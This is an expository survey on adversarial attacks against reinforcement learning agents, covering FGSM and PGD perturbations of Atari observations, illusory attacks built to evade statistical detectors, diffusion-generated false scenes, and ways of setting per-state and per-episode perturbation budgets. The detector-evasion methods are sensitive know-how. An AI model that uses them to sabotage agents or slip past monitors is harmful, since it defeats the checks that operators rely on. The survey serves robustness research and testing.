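# Reducing the average perturbation in adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents

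## What is an adversarial attack on a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, walk in simulation and steer cars. In most current work a neural network chooses the actions, and a change to its input that is too slight for a person to notice can make it choose a different action. An adversarial attack exploits this weakness by making small, deliberate changes to what a trained agent observes, so that the agent acts badly and earns less reward.

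An attacker can make such changes at every step of a task or only at a few, and the changes can be large or tiny. The question of how little change an attack needs, averaged over the whole task, concerns reinforcement learning as much as neural networks. Discussing it requires some terms, which the video game Pong can illustrate.

### Pong as a decision problem

Pong is a simple table-tennis game. In the Atari version, documented in Farama's *Pong*, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own. A game runs until one side has 21 points, so the agent's final score lies between −21 and +21.

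The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A single Pong image does not contain enough information to be such a state, because it shows where the ball is but not where it is going. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) therefore gives its network the last four images together, each in grey and 84 pixels square. A Pong state s_t is then a list of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

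A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the total reward of an episode, which in Pong is one game. With discounting it is

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The value function V^π(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a, whatever π recommends, and follows π from then on. The two functions fit together:

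Q^π(s, a) = Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′)]

An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. If the ball is a few steps from the agent's edge of the screen and a little below the paddle, moving down might have a Q-value of 0.7, because the agent will return the ball and probably win the point, while moving up might have a Q-value of −0.9. When the ball has just left the agent's paddle, all the actions have nearly the same Q-value, because the agent has plenty of time to recover from a wrong move. The deep Q-network (DQN) that Mnih and colleagues trained estimates the Q-value of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

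### Changing the observation and nothing else

The agent under attack is the victim. Its training is over and its policy stays fixed. At step t the game is in the true state s_t, the attacker adds a perturbation δ_t, and the victim acts on the sum:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t + δ_t), and then s_{t+1} ~ p(· | s_t, a_t)

The perturbation appears only in the left-hand formula. The victim chooses its action from a slightly altered picture, but the ball stays where it was and the game continues from the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalized this setting, using the example of a car that plans its route from faulty GPS coordinates and drives into a wall.

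Zhang and colleagues also restrict the attacker to a set of permitted observations around each true state. Without a restriction the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace the screen with any picture. The usual restriction is a per-state budget ε, the largest perturbation the attacker may add at one step. A limit can also cover the whole episode.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists four targets besides observations: the environment, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. An attacker who controls the actions can replace "down" with "up" before it reaches the game. An attacker who controls the environment can move the ball, but the victim observes the ball's real position and may still reach it. Tampering with rewards or data during training, called poisoning, makes the agent learn the wrong thing. An attacker limited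 to observations has the least direct control, because the victim has learned to play well and the attacker can obtain only actions that the victim's own policy would choose for some permitted picture.

### How large is a perturbation?

A perturbation is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the observation, and a norm measures the size of that list as a single number. Four norms are common, and which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm used.

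| Norm | Definition | (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of coordinates changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | largest absolute change | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The right-hand perturbation is larger in L0 and L1 but smaller in L2 and L∞, so a reported perturbation size is meaningful only if the norm is known. The norms of a single perturbation can also differ greatly when the input has as many coordinates as Pong's. If black is 0 and white is 1, changing each of the 28,224 coordinates by 0.001 gives an L∞ norm of 0.001, an L2 norm of 0.168 and an L1 norm of about 28.

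### Computing the perturbation: FGSM and PGD

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) distinguish two problems an attacker can try to solve. The first is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the network's output, and the second is to find the perturbation within a fixed budget ε that changes the output most. The best-known methods solve the second problem.

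*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Its derivation starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ therefore changes the output by w·δ, where w is the vector of weights. If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the output rises most when each one moves by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. For n coordinates with weights of average magnitude m, the increase is εmn. In Pong, with ε = 0.001 and m = 0.1, the output rises by 2.8, although no pixel has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size barely changes the output, because its contributions mostly cancel.

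Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a neural network is close enough to linear near any given input for the same method to work. The attack uses the gradient in place of the weights. Against a policy, it works as follows.

1. Feed the true state s_t to the victim's network and note the action a⁺ to which it gives the highest probability.
2. Define a loss J(s) = −log π(a⁺ | s), which grows as that action becomes less likely.
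3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the input, which gives the effect of each pixel on the loss.
4. Keep only the signs and multiply by the budget:

δ_t = ε · sign(∇_s J(s_t))

If the gradient is (0.02, −0.5, 0.0001) and ε is 0.001, the FGSM perturbation is (0.001, −0.001, 0.001). The third pixel changes as much as the second, even though it has far less influence. FGSM therefore changes practically every pixel by the full ε, even when a smaller change would have flipped the action.

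One gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps instead and computes a new gradient after each. Starting from x⁰, a random point within the budget, it repeats

x^{k+1} = Π( x^k + α · sign(∇_x J(x^k)) )

where α is the step length and Π is the projection back into the permitted set. For an L∞ budget the projection is simple: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its true value goes back to the nearest permitted value. After K steps the perturbation is δ_t = x^K − s_t. FGSM is the special case of one step of length ε from the true state.

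In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They ran it on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points per image and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their results are good evidence about the loss on a single input, but they don't establish whether a high loss at each step is the best way to lower an agent's return.

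Both methods need the victim's gradients, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the victim's parameters. A black-box attacker, who lacks this access, can train a separate network on the same task and compute perturbations for that network, which may also work on the victim.

### The first attacks on Atari agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, reported the first attacks of this kind on agents that had finished training. (Behzadan and Munir had published a report on disrupting an agent's training a month earlier.) Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained on four Atari games, including Pong, with three learning algorithms: DQN, TRPO and A3C. TRPO and A3C train a policy directly. A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its policy jumps from one action to another and the gradient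 is zero almost everywhere. To compute the attack on DQN, they converted the Q-values into smooth probabilities.

In many cases an FGSM attack with an L∞ budget of 0.001 cut the victim's score by half or more. Scores tended to fall most for agents trained with DQN. A change of 0.001 is smaller than the step between neighbouring shades in an ordinary 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.004), so saving the perturbed image in that format makes it identical to the original. No human observer could notice such an attack, but it requires an attacker who can directly change the numbers that enter the network.

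Huang and colleagues also tried L2 and L1 versions, setting each budget to the norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel by ε. Under the L1 budget, the attacker can concentrate the total change on a few influential pixels. With ε = 0.001 and 28,224 coordinates, the budget is enough to turn about 28 of them from black to white. The L1 version did the most damage for a given ε. In one Pong example, the perturbation amounted to a fake ball drawn below the real one, and the victim missed the real ball.

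Black-box attacks, which used perturbations computed on another network, did less damage than white-box attacks. They were weaker still when that network had been trained with a different algorithm from the agent's, but even then they lowered the score considerably in most games.

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) independently attacked an A3C agent playing Pong and added a comparison with random noise. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, while noise of around 0.05 severely degraded its play. FGSM succeeded at far lower levels; they tested it at 0.001 and 0.005.

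Zhang and colleagues attacked a standard DQN agent with a stronger method, ten steps of PGD with an L∞ limit of 1/255. The agent's Pong score fell from +21 to −21, the lowest possible. An agent they had trained to resist perturbations still scored +21 under the same attack. The score of −21 shows how much damage the attack did, but not whether a tenth of the perturbation would have been enough. Huang and colleagues' results don't show this either, because they perturbed every frame and varied only ε.

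### Why a sequence of decisions is different

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when it changes the label, and a mistake on one image has no effect on the next. With a reinforcement learning agent, changing an action does not guarantee that the attack succeeds, and a mistake can affect what happens later. In Pong, a perturbation can fail in more than one way.

A perturbation may fail to change the victim's action at all. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the game then continues exactly as it would have without the attack. A perturbation may also change the action without affecting the game. Pong offers six actions, but Kos and Song checked each by hand and found only three distinct effects: up, down and stay. According to *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019), the FIRE button does the same as no button, and LEFT and RIGHT each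 have a duplicate. Switching the victim from one duplicate to the other therefore has no effect on the game. Even a change of movement may do the victim no harm while the ball is on the far side of the screen. States where the choice of action matters little are common enough to have influenced network design: the architecture in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) estimates the value of a state separately from the effects of the actions in it.

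At other moments one wrong action decides the point. The Q-function gives the price. If the attacker changes the action from a to a′ at step t and then leaves the victim alone, the expected loss is

Q^π(s_t, a) − Q^π(s_t, a′)

In the example above, this difference is 0.7 − (−0.9) = 1.6 when the ball is close and below the paddle, and close to zero when the ball is on its way to the opponent. The loss J that FGSM and PGD increase does not include this difference. It measures how far the victim has moved from its preferred action, regardless of how much worse the replacement action is.

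The formula is also no longer exact if the attacker plans to attack again, because Q^π is defined for a victim that plays undisturbed from the next step on. A wrong move now changes the paddle's position, which may make a later perturbation more or less harmful. FGSM and PGD, used as described here, are myopic attacks because they optimise the effect on the current action and ignore the states that follow.

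If a few steps carry most of the cost, an attacker who perturbs every frame is wasting most of the effort, and the per-state budget ε does not register the waste. An attack that perturbs all 1,000 steps of an episode by 0.001 and one that perturbs only 50 of them by 0.001 have the same ε. The average perturbation tells them apart. For an episode of T steps it is

(1/T) Σ_t ‖δ_t‖

where the sum runs over every step and an unattacked step counts as zero. It comes to 0.001 for the attack on all 1,000 steps and 0.00005 for the attack on 50.

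## Why does the average size of the perturbations matter?

The usual reason for keeping perturbations small is to hide the attack. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) equates a smaller L∞ distance between the true and perturbed observations with better stealth. Perturbing fewer steps should also help. If a monitor checks every observation separately and has a 1% chance of noticing a perturbed one, it will notice an attack on 50 steps with a probability of about 40%, and an attack on 1,000 steps almost certainly. The average perturbation falls when the attacker makes smaller changes or fewer of them, so it seems like a natural measure of how conspicuous an attack is.

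Attackers may also want to reduce computation. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that generates a new image for each attacked frame. This took about 5 seconds per frame with one type of image generator, too long for an attack on a running agent, and about 0.2 seconds with another. Leaving most frames unperturbed therefore saves the attacker computation. The amount of computation depends on the attack ratio and hardly at all on the norm, since FGSM needs one gradient per attacked step whether ε is 0.001 or 0.1.

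The last reason is that anyone who wants to rely on an agent needs to know how much perturbation it can take before it fails. Testers estimate that amount by attacking the agent.

### What a successful attack proves

Fix a victim, a norm and a target return g. Let b*(g) be the smallest average perturbation with which some attack lowers the victim's expected return to g. Nobody can try every attack, so for a large neural network b*(g) is generally unknown. But an attack that reaches the target with an average perturbation of b proves that

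b*(g) ≤ b

A failed attack doesn't establish a lower bound on b*(g), because a better attack might have succeeded with a perturbation of the same size. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every attack within a budget.

For example, Zhang and colleagues' PGD attack on Pong proves that b*(−21) is at most 1/255 for that agent in the L∞ norm. If perturbing only one frame in twenty by the same amount would have had the same effect, b*(−21) is at most a twentieth of that.

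An inefficient attack therefore makes an agent look safer than it is, sometimes by a wide margin. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on an agent playing CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a return of 500 if it never drops the pole. With a per-state L2 budget of 0.05, a simple attack that needs no training left the return at 485, while a learned attack cut it to 9.4. The simple attack needed a budget of 0.2 to do comparable damage, bringing the return to 18.3. A tester who had only the simple attack would have concluded that the smallest budget that does serious damage was between 0.05 and 0.2, when it was 0.05 or less.

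Defended agents are even easier to overrate, because an attack can fail for reasons specific to the defence. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) protected simulated robots with one network that detects suspicious observations and another that cleans them. They also tried adaptive attacks, which target the defence and the policy together. These changed the robots' rewards by between −28% and +63% compared with the earlier attacks. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the earlier attack, so the best adaptive attack can never leave a robot with a higher reward than the earlier one did. Where the reward rose, the attacker's optimization had missed a better attack. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fooling two networks at once and to the randomness in the defence.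 Both explanations are plausible, and under either one the figures are weak evidence about b*(g) for the defended robots. Weak attacks are also a problem for developers who train agents against attacks, because they do little to prepare the agent for stronger ones.

### Small perturbations that a detector can find

Keeping perturbations small to hide an attack assumes that small perturbations are hard to detect. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, were among the first to question this assumption for reinforcement learning. They wrote that researchers had limited the norm in "the hope that this constraint will make the attack imperceptible". They objected that whether a victim notices an attack depends on its detection method, and that the norm doesn't reflect how the system normally moves from one state to the next. The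 norm is a good guide to detectability if the victim can compare its observations with a reference signal, but the victim often has none.

Their alternative uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as samples from P make Q look less plausible. Russo and Proutiere studied an attacker who changes the victim's actions, so the victim can discover the attack only by noticing that its actions lead to unexpected states. Let I be the average KL divergence per step between the transitions under attack and the normal ones. If the victim accepts one false alarm every M steps on average, then for large M the expected delay before it detects the attack is at least about

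ln(M) / I

A rule called CUSUM comes close to this limit. It adds up the evidence for an attack step by step, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The formula does not include the perturbation's norm, so perturbations of the same size can take very different times to detect. Suppose a sensor reading is normally distributed around its predicted value with standard deviation σ, and the attacker shifts it by δ. The KL divergence is then δ²/(2σ²). For a shift of 0.01 and a noisy sensor with σ = 0.1, the divergence is 0.005, and a victim with M = 1,000 needs about 1,400 steps to detect the attack. For a precise sensor with σ = 0.001, the same shift gives a divergence of 50, and the victim needs only one reading.

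Russo and Proutiere tested the idea on an inventory problem, in which the victim manages a stock of goods under uncertain demand. They compared an attack that could alter each action by at most 3 units with one that limited the information rate I. They tuned both attacks to do similar damage, and the detector took roughly three times as long to flag the second one.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to perturbed observations. Let ρ be the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does in a normal episode, and ρ_ν the corresponding distribution under an attack ν. An illusory attack minimizes the victim's return subject to

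KL( ρ ‖ ρ_ν ) ≤ κ

where κ is a limit on detectability. (Franzmeyer and colleagues write it as ε, which here stands for the per-state budget.) If the divergence is zero, they call the attack perfect, and no statistical test on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing. The guarantee assumes that the victim has nothing else to go on. In particular, it does not receive its true rewards while the attack is under way, since a victim that could see its score collapse would not need a test.

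Their smallest example has a single step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the victim chooses between two actions. Suppose the right action pays 2 in A and 1/2 in B, and the wrong one pays nothing, which reproduces the returns they report. Without an attack the victim always chooses correctly and expects

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

An ordinary attacker always shows the victim the wrong state, so the victim chooses wrongly every time and its return is 0. However, the victim now observes A in two out of three episodes instead of one out of three. This difference becomes obvious over a few dozen episodes.

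A perfect illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The victim then observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as often as it would without an attack. It chooses correctly only when the state is B and the attacker doesn't change the observation, which happens with probability 1/3. Its expected reward is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which the attacker could reduce to zero if it didn't have to stay undetectable.

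In this example, the attacker can also achieve a smaller average perturbation than either of these attacks by replacing A with B and leaving B unchanged. If replacing one state with the other takes a perturbation of norm d, the attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | Average perturbation | Probability of observing A | Expected return | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
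| Always swap | d | 2/3 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Perfect illusory | 2d/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Swap A only | d/3 | 0 | 1/3 | infinite |

Swapping only A removes two thirds of the return by perturbing one third of the episodes. But it is easy to detect, because the agent never observes state A, and the chance of that happening in 20 normal episodes is about 0.0003. The illusory attacker has to perturb twice as much on average, and it uses the additional perturbations to keep the frequencies of the observed states the same as in normal episodes.

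### Detectors and human viewers

In longer tasks, a perfect illusory attack shows the victim a different episode. In CartPole, the attacker mirrors the starting position, so a pole leaning left appears to lean right, and then simulates how the imaginary pole would respond to the victim's actions. The victim balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls. The victim's return dropped from 500 to 30.1, and the detector flagged 3.1% of attacked episodes, compared with 3.2% of normal ones. In Hopper, where the agent controls a one-legged robot, the same method only reduced the return from 958 to 679.

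Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attacks that are nearly illusory. A second agent learns to choose the perturbations and is penalized when an observation differs from what the environment's dynamics predict from the previous observation and action. The victims had a detector that learned the normal dynamics and used a CUSUM rule set to raise a false alarm in 3% of episodes. The table compares these attacks, at an L2 budget of 0.2 per state, with an ordinary learned attack at a quarter of that budget.

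| Task | Normal return | Ordinary attack, budget 0.05: return | Detected | Illusory attack, budget 0.2: return | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −797 | 76% | −980 | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9.4 | 81% | 11.0 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,571 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | 144 | 87% | −261 | 1.6% |

The attack with the larger budget was far harder to detect in every task, and it also did more damage in two of them. This is strong evidence against using ε as a measure of stealth, but weaker evidence that the learned attacks are undetectable. The detector flagged none of the attacked HalfCheetah episodes but 3.1% of the normal ones, which suggests that the attacked episodes were unusually regular. A detector that also checked for too little variation might have caught them. Franzmeyer and colleagues had also adjusted the limit κ to the sensitivity of this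 detector.

They also showed ten graduate students short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and asked whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. The students judged the system to be different in 34% of the normal videos, 81% of those under the ordinary learned attack, 83% of those under the simple attack and 32% of those under the illusory attack. The gap between the illusory attack and the other two is large enough to take seriously even with ten participants. The similar rates for the normal videos and the illusory attack are less informative, because so small a study could easily miss a modest difference, and the students misjudged about a third of the normal videos.

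Attacking fewer steps does not guarantee stealth. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tested attacks on LeWorldModel, a system that predicts its next observation, which lets a monitor flag large prediction errors. The attacker shifted a block in the image by 17 pixels. When only one frame in a clip was false, the prediction error rose by a factor of 23 to 132, and the monitor flagged every clip. When the attacker altered every frame consistently, the error rose by a factor of 2.8 to 5.6, and the monitor flagged 42–59% of clips at a false-positive rate of 5%. A single false frame has a much lower average perturbation, but it makes the block appear to jump and then jump back.

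### Changing what the picture shows

Sun and colleagues also object that, for agents that see images, norm limits may rule out the most damaging perturbations. Their argument depends on recent defences built from diffusion models, which are neural networks that learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing it in stages. One such defence, DMBP, uses a diffusion model and the recent history to reconstruct the true observation before the agent acts. Another, DP-DQN, adds a diffusion-based denoiser to an agent trained to make pessimistic assumptions about the true state.

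Sun and colleagues tested the DP-DQN defense on Freeway, an Atari road-crossing game where an undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. Under three L∞ attacks, including PGD, the defended agent scored between 30.0 and 30.8 with a per-state budget of 1/255. At 15/255, where the noise is plainly visible, it still scored between 29.0 and 29.4, so a fifteenfold larger budget lowered its score by only about one point. They explain that such noise hardly ever changes what the image shows. In their driving simulator, pedestrians at a crossing appear in the same place even at 15/255, and a denoiser can recover the scene.

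Their own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to draw a false scene. For each attacked frame it combines three influences:

1. The model generates a plausible next frame from the recent history.
2. At each stage of denoising, the attacker pushes the frame towards one that makes the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state.
3. A second network, trained to reproduce normal frames, pushes the result back towards images that it can reproduce well, which keeps the frame realistic.

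One version, SHIFT-O, uses the true history and makes local changes, such as removing the pedestrians. The other, SHIFT-I, uses the history the victim has observed, and can show a car as having passed the crossing when it has not. In Freeway, SHIFT-O reduced DP-DQN's score to 21.8 and SHIFT-I reduced it to 10.6. In Pong, an agent defended by DMBP scored 20.8 out of 21 under PGD at 1/255, but −20 under SHIFT-I.

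These experiments show that norm-limited attacks can be a poor test of a defended agent. They don't show that the defences withstand every perturbation of 15/255, because the evidence consists of attacks that failed. PGD changed the defended Freeway agent's action in only about 3% of steps, and a better optimized attack with the same limit might change many more. The protection was also less complete in a highway-driving task with continuous actions, where a norm-limited attack lowered the return of an agent with DMBP from 22.5 to 16.8.

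SHIFT's changes can be large by one measure and small by another. In Freeway, frames from its history-conditioned diffusion model were closer to the true frames in L2 distance than PGD's, even when PGD had a small budget. Adding a false car changes a few pixels a lot, which gives a large L∞ norm, while PGD changes nearly every pixel slightly. An L2 limit might allow the false car that an L∞ limit excludes.

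In Sun and colleagues' tests on Freeway, a larger ε made a given type of attack easier to detect, but ε alone did not determine whether an attack was detected. The detectors, which looked for unusual changes between successive frames, caught all the L∞ attacks at ε = 15/255 but neither version of SHIFT. At ε = 1/255, they missed PGD but caught another attack.

Distance from the true state still matters for SHIFT-I, because a victim that obtains even one true frame, for example from a second camera, can detect that the imaginary scene is wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a trilemma: existing attacks can change the meaning of a scene, agree with its history or stay close to the true states, but none does all three well. Agreeing with the history also requires perturbing more steps. When they allowed SHIFT-I to mislead the victim at only a quarter of the steps, it still generated false frames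 in between to keep the sequence consistent, so it changed far more than a quarter of the observations.

### Why researchers still use norms

Measures of detectability are hard to compute. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the error in estimating the relevant distributions from N samples shrinks only as N^(−4/(4+d)), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes four times as much data for CartPole, which has four dimensions, and about 38 times as much for HalfCheetah, which has 17. For a single Atari frame of 7,056 pixels, no feasible amount of data would be enough. Sun and colleagues say that illusory attacks do not scale to images. They concede that their own definition of a realistic state takes too much computation to check, so they use the reconstruction error of a trained network instead. The measured detectability therefore depends on which network or detector is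 trained.

A norm, by contrast, takes one line of code, and everyone who computes it gets the same result. It also defines the precise set of permitted perturbations that a certificate needs. Even research on stealth still relies on norms for this reason. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave illusory attacks the same budgets as the other attacks to make the comparison fair, and *CIVA* (2026) runs a version of the illusory attack within a fixed per-state budget. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both the size of its perturbations and how often two detectors find them.

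Stealth is therefore a much weaker reason to keep perturbations small than the early literature assumed. It is strongest when the victim has an independent reading of the true state, or when comparing budgets for the same type of attack. Saving effort is still a good reason to attack fewer steps, but seldom a reason to make each perturbation smaller. Small perturbations also remain useful for measuring robustness, because an agent that fails after a small average change to its observations is fragile whether or not anyone would have noticed the change.

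## How are perturbation budgets set for a state and for an episode?

Measuring robustness requires a limit on the attacker, and the choice of limit affects both the size and the timing of the perturbations. Li, Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, sort the limits in earlier work into two kinds. A magnitude constraint restricts how large a change the attacker can make, and a volume constraint restricts how much of the data the attacker can change. The average perturbation depends on both, because

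average perturbation = attack ratio × mean perturbation norm at the attacked steps

An attack that perturbs 5% of the steps by 0.02 has the same average perturbation as one that perturbs every step by 0.001. Most studies of attacks on observations limit the magnitude of each perturbation but let the attacker perturb any number of steps.

### Limits on a single step

The usual budget is one number for all steps:

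‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε for every t

A fixed limit on the perturbation at each state remains standard. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) presents a way to train robust agents. In its continuous tasks, the permitted observations form an L∞ ball of radius ε around the true state, and the agent knows ε, or an upper bound on it, while it learns. A fixed ε is convenient for such a defence because the agent can prepare for a known set of false observations.

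The permitted set that Zhang and colleagues use, written B(s), is more general:

s_t + δ_t ∈ B(s_t)

The set of states that the adversary can show the agent, B(s), can be larger in some states than in others. A car's GPS error might be a few metres on an open road and much more between tall buildings. Zhang and colleagues use sensor error to justify restricting the adversary to B(s), which should contain states close enough to the true one that the observation remains meaningful. But in their experiments, B(s) is an L∞ ball with the same radius in every state of a task.

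For images, researchers first justified a particular ε on the grounds that the perturbation was invisible, as with Huang and colleagues' 0.001. Zhang and colleagues' 1/255 is one shade of an 8-bit image. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) tests Atari agents at 0.01 to 0.05, or about 3 to 13 shades. Budgets of this size are useful for comparing defended agents. On a scale where an undefended DQN scores 1 without an attack, that DQN dropped to 0 at ε = 0.01, while two defended agents looked equally robust, with scores of 0.93 and 0.95. At 0.05, the first defended agent still scored 0.74, but the second scored only 0.21.

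Robot sensors measure angles, speeds and forces in different units, so Zhang and colleagues apply ε to normalized states. Normalizing usually means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In that case, ε = 0.075 permits an error of up to 7.5% of a standard deviation in every reading. The table gives their budgets for five simulated tasks, and the return of an undefended agent trained with the DDPG algorithm under the strongest of five attacks.

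| Task | ε (L∞) | Return without attack | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 | 790 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 | 606 |
| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 | 142 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 | −27.9 |

The budget for Reacher, a robot arm, is 1.5, which is 30 times the budget of 0.05 for Walker2d, a two-legged walker. Sensor error is unlikely to explain such a large difference between simulated robots. A simpler explanation is that each budget was chosen to be large enough to seriously harm an undefended agent. That is reasonable for comparing agents on one task, but the budgets can't be used to compare robustness between tasks, so an agent that survives 1.5 in Reacher isn't 30 times as robust as one that survives 0.05 in Walker2d.

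*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies the L∞ limit to the raw readings, before the victim normalizes them, so each environment needs its own budget. If two readings on the same robot have standard deviations of 0.2 and 5, a raw budget of 0.1 permits an error of half a standard deviation in the first and a fiftieth in the second. A normalized budget of 0.1 permits a tenth of a standard deviation in both.

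### Limits on a whole episode

The simplest volume constraint caps the number of attacked steps. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017), a variable b_t equals 1 if the attacker perturbs step t and 0 otherwise, and the attacker minimizes the return subject to

Σ_t b_t ≤ Γ

where Γ is much smaller than the length of the episode. Finding the best steps by trying every combination is hopeless. There are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 steps out of 1,000, and each perturbation also changes the states in which the later ones take effect. Lin and colleagues therefore chose the steps with a rule of thumb. The cap does not restrict the size of a perturbation, so it needs a per-state budget as well. The two together limit the average perturbation to Γε/T.

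An episode budget restricts all the perturbations jointly. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses the L2 norm of the whole sequence:

√( Σ_t ‖δ_t‖₂² ) ≤ B

The attacker decides how to divide B among the steps, and may use all of it on one.

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), where the attacker changes the victim's actions, has a more general version. The perturbations of several successive steps form the columns of a matrix Δ, and the attacker must satisfy ‖Δ‖_{p,q} ≤ B. A common definition of this mixed norm takes the p-norm of each column and then the q-norm of the resulting list of sizes. If q is infinite, the largest perturbation counts and the budget is a per-state one. If p and q are both 2, it is the L2 episode budget. If q is 1, the sizes simply add up, and dividing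 by the number of steps gives a limit on the average perturbation:

(1/T) Σ_t ‖δ_t‖ ≤ b

All of these limits apply to every episode. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, limit the expected cost instead, so the attacker may spend more in some cases if it spends less in others. Their attacker acts during training and misrepresents the environment's transition probabilities. If X is the true set of probabilities, Y the set the victim observes and C(X → Y) the cost of replacing one with the other, the attacker chooses a random replacement rule that solves

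minimize I(X; Y) subject to E[ C(X → Y) ] ≤ B

The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much Y reveals about X. Here, B limits the expected cost, not an L2 norm.

In one example, an enemy sends probing drones to find out whether a country has strong air defences, which it considers 50% likely. The country tosses a coin to decide whether to use air defences against the probes, regardless of how strong they are, so the enemy learns nothing. Suppose misrepresenting the truth uses 1 unit of a budget and revealing it uses none. The coin toss then uses 0.5 units on average. Always misrepresenting the truth would use 1 unit and be useless against an enemy who knew the rule and could reverse it. If the budget is only 0.1 units on average, the best rule misrepresents the truth 10% of the time. The enemy then learns 0.53 of the 1 bit it wants, and its best guess is wrong 10% of the time.

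Lu and colleagues prove that the victim's expected loss is at least the probability of a wrong guess multiplied by the smallest loss a wrong policy can cause. This holds for any defence, provided each possible environment has a different best policy. The proof applies to a victim that is still learning, so it does not give a bound for attacks on a trained one.

An expected-cost budget also makes sense for a trained victim, but it lets an attacker reduce the average perturbation by skipping games. Suppose an attack with an average perturbation of 0.01 lowers a Pong score from +21 to −21. If the attacker skips every second game, the expected average perturbation is 0.005 and the expected score is 0, so half the budget does half the damage. A method that aims to reduce the average has to do better than skipping games.

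### Converting one budget into another

If an attacker uses the full per-state L2 budget ε at all T steps, the L2 norm of the whole sequence is

B = ε√T

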